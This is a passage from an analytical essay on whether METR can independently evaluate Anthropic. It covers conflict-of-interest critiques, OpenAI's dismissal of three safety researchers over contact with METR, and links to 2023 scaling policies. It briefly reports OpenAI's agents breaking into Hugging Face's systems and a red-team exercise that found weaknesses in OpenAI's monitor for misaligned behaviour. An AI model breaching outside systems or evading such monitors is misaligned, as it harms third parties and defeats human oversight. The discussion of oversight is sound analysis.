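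The finding also lost much of its uncertainty as it spread. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That line fairly summarizes METR's central judgment but omits that METR considered 1.3 possible.

### The case against METR's independence

In September, two months before these assessments, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) had answered its title question with a flat no. Gyges was responding most immediately to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks.

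Gyges cited METR's disclosure that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also worked in Constellation, a shared research center that hosted some laboratory staff. Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit, and so would one whose managers had such ties to the client's managers.

METR's size was another objection. METR had told the press that it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic had thousands, and Gyges thought only a tiny fraction of METR's staff worked directly on evaluating models. METR now lists 27 technical staff, so it has more researchers than Gyges implied, though they also assess other companies and do their own research.

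Gyges also thought METR's finances were too close to Anthropic's. The free tokens were worth millions of dollars. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had funded the organization from which METR emerged. Coefficient Giving's main donors had invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Karnofsky, now worked there. METR had mostly ended its relationship with Coefficient Giving, but Gyges pointed to $10 million it had recently received from a RAND program that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspected an understanding that the money would reach METR, but admitted being unable to prove it.

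The financial argument is the weakest of these. METR's donors have changed a good deal since 2023, it can't sell its tokens, and it had about $71 million in new commitments by August. The argument about authority is much stronger. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor for writing an unwelcome report, but METR's staff know that Anthropic can dismiss them. Gyges thought Anthropic could at least have signed an agreement that gave a real auditor enforceable powers.

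METR can answer by pointing to its record. In May it told readers that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and in November it disputed the company's public account of how fast its research was moving. A group that simply wanted to please Anthropic probably would not have done either. But METR agreed both times that the risk was low, so it has not yet faced the hardest test of its independence, which would be announcing that a model was too dangerous to keep developing while the company insisted otherwise.

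METR also publishes a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflicts it can't remove. Critics can therefore cite METR's own statements when criticizing it, as Gyges did. Disclosure doesn't remove a conflict, but it helps readers decide how far to trust a report.

One METR employee shared part of Gyges' skepticism. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written in a personal capacity, Cotra thought the science was not yet ready for talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies did not make standardized claims about risk that somebody could cleanly verify, and there were no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra wanted companies to make the evidence public so that researchers could work out better standards. Six weeks later, METR had to publish an assessment whose most important evidence readers could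 not see.

In December, Bak-Coleman (2026) made a more technical criticism in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, which found several gaps in the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions for independent assessments. The forum is an association of evaluation groups, and METR completes a checklist based on its conditions. The checklist covers whether evaluators work for the company during the assessment, but not whether they recently worked there or have been offered a job there. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, counts interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

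During the November assessment, one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR mentioned this in its disclosures but could truthfully answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Tom Cunningham had left OpenAI for METR before he contributed to the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist did not include his recent job. Few people understand frontier models well without having worked at a frontier laboratory, so a rule against hiring them would leave evaluators short of expertise. A rule against assessing a company while negotiating for a job there would sacrifice much less expertise and would remove an obvious reason to soften the assessment.

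### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI also depended on METR for credibility in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the company brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In October, contact with METR became an issue in a dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers.

OpenAI confirmed on October 9 that it had fired the researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press). The company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say what information the three had mishandled.

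Korbak said he was told he had been fired because of the way he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job and said he had received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI systems. According to a letter the three posted to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In the letter, the three warned that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement inside the company, and they asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside safety monitors.

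Both accounts could be partly true. An employee who works with an outside evaluator has to decide many times a day how much to tell it, and the company may sincerely think the employee told it too much. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) describes the disagreement as being over how staff may work with outside evaluators. Outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissals were fair without seeing the messages and the rules OpenAI applied.

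METR's account of Anthropic relied partly on about fifteen interviews. Employees who fear for their jobs may give short answers in interviews, so a company can limit what an evaluator learns without refusing any request. To protect against this, the company and the evaluator could agree in writing, before the work begins, on what employees may tell the evaluator, and the company could promise not to punish anyone who follows the agreement.

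OpenAI maintained relations with METR. On October 22, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, attacked OpenAI's internal system for detecting misaligned behavior. They found several new weaknesses. In November, OpenAI announced its own embedded assessors, including Goodfire, a company in which OpenAI's main competitor, Anthropic, had invested in 2025. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

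### How much of this goes back to 2023

Laboratories had already let ARC Evals test their models before it proposed responsible scaling policies (RSPs). The proposal gave evaluators something more specific to check. When METR said in November that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a threshold, the claim had force because Anthropic had published that threshold. Otherwise, nobody could have tied the 1.97 figure for research speed to a commitment.

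Anthropic wrote its first sabotage report in 2025, partly to practice for obligations it might later have under its scaling policy. METR reviewed that report, and a year later the company offered it employee-like access. In this case, the proposal seems to have brought the two sides closer together while still allowing METR to say when it found an argument inadequate.

The embedded team resulted less from the proposal than from the events of 2026, above all the breach at Hugging Face and the acceleration that had alarmed Amodei. OpenAI called METR in because of an accident, not because a model had failed a dangerous-capability evaluation. Companies facing that much public alarm would probably have wanted a respected outsider's opinion even if nobody had written an RSP. The dates don't clearly separate the causes, though, because METR's team started work at Anthropic on August 12, after the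 breach but before Amodei's essay.

The proposal relied on the conditional pause to give evaluators leverage, but Anthropic had dropped that pause as a general commitment six months before it let METR's team in. By then, an unwelcome finding could embarrass the company but would not automatically stop a training run, which may have made it easier for Anthropic to give the team access.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have made outside scrutiny less dependent on management. Mowshowitz observed in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust can request an external review of a Risk Report but had not done so for the August one. METR reviewed parts of that report anyway, with the company's agreement. Large developers will not be able to refuse the audits that Illinois requires from 2028.
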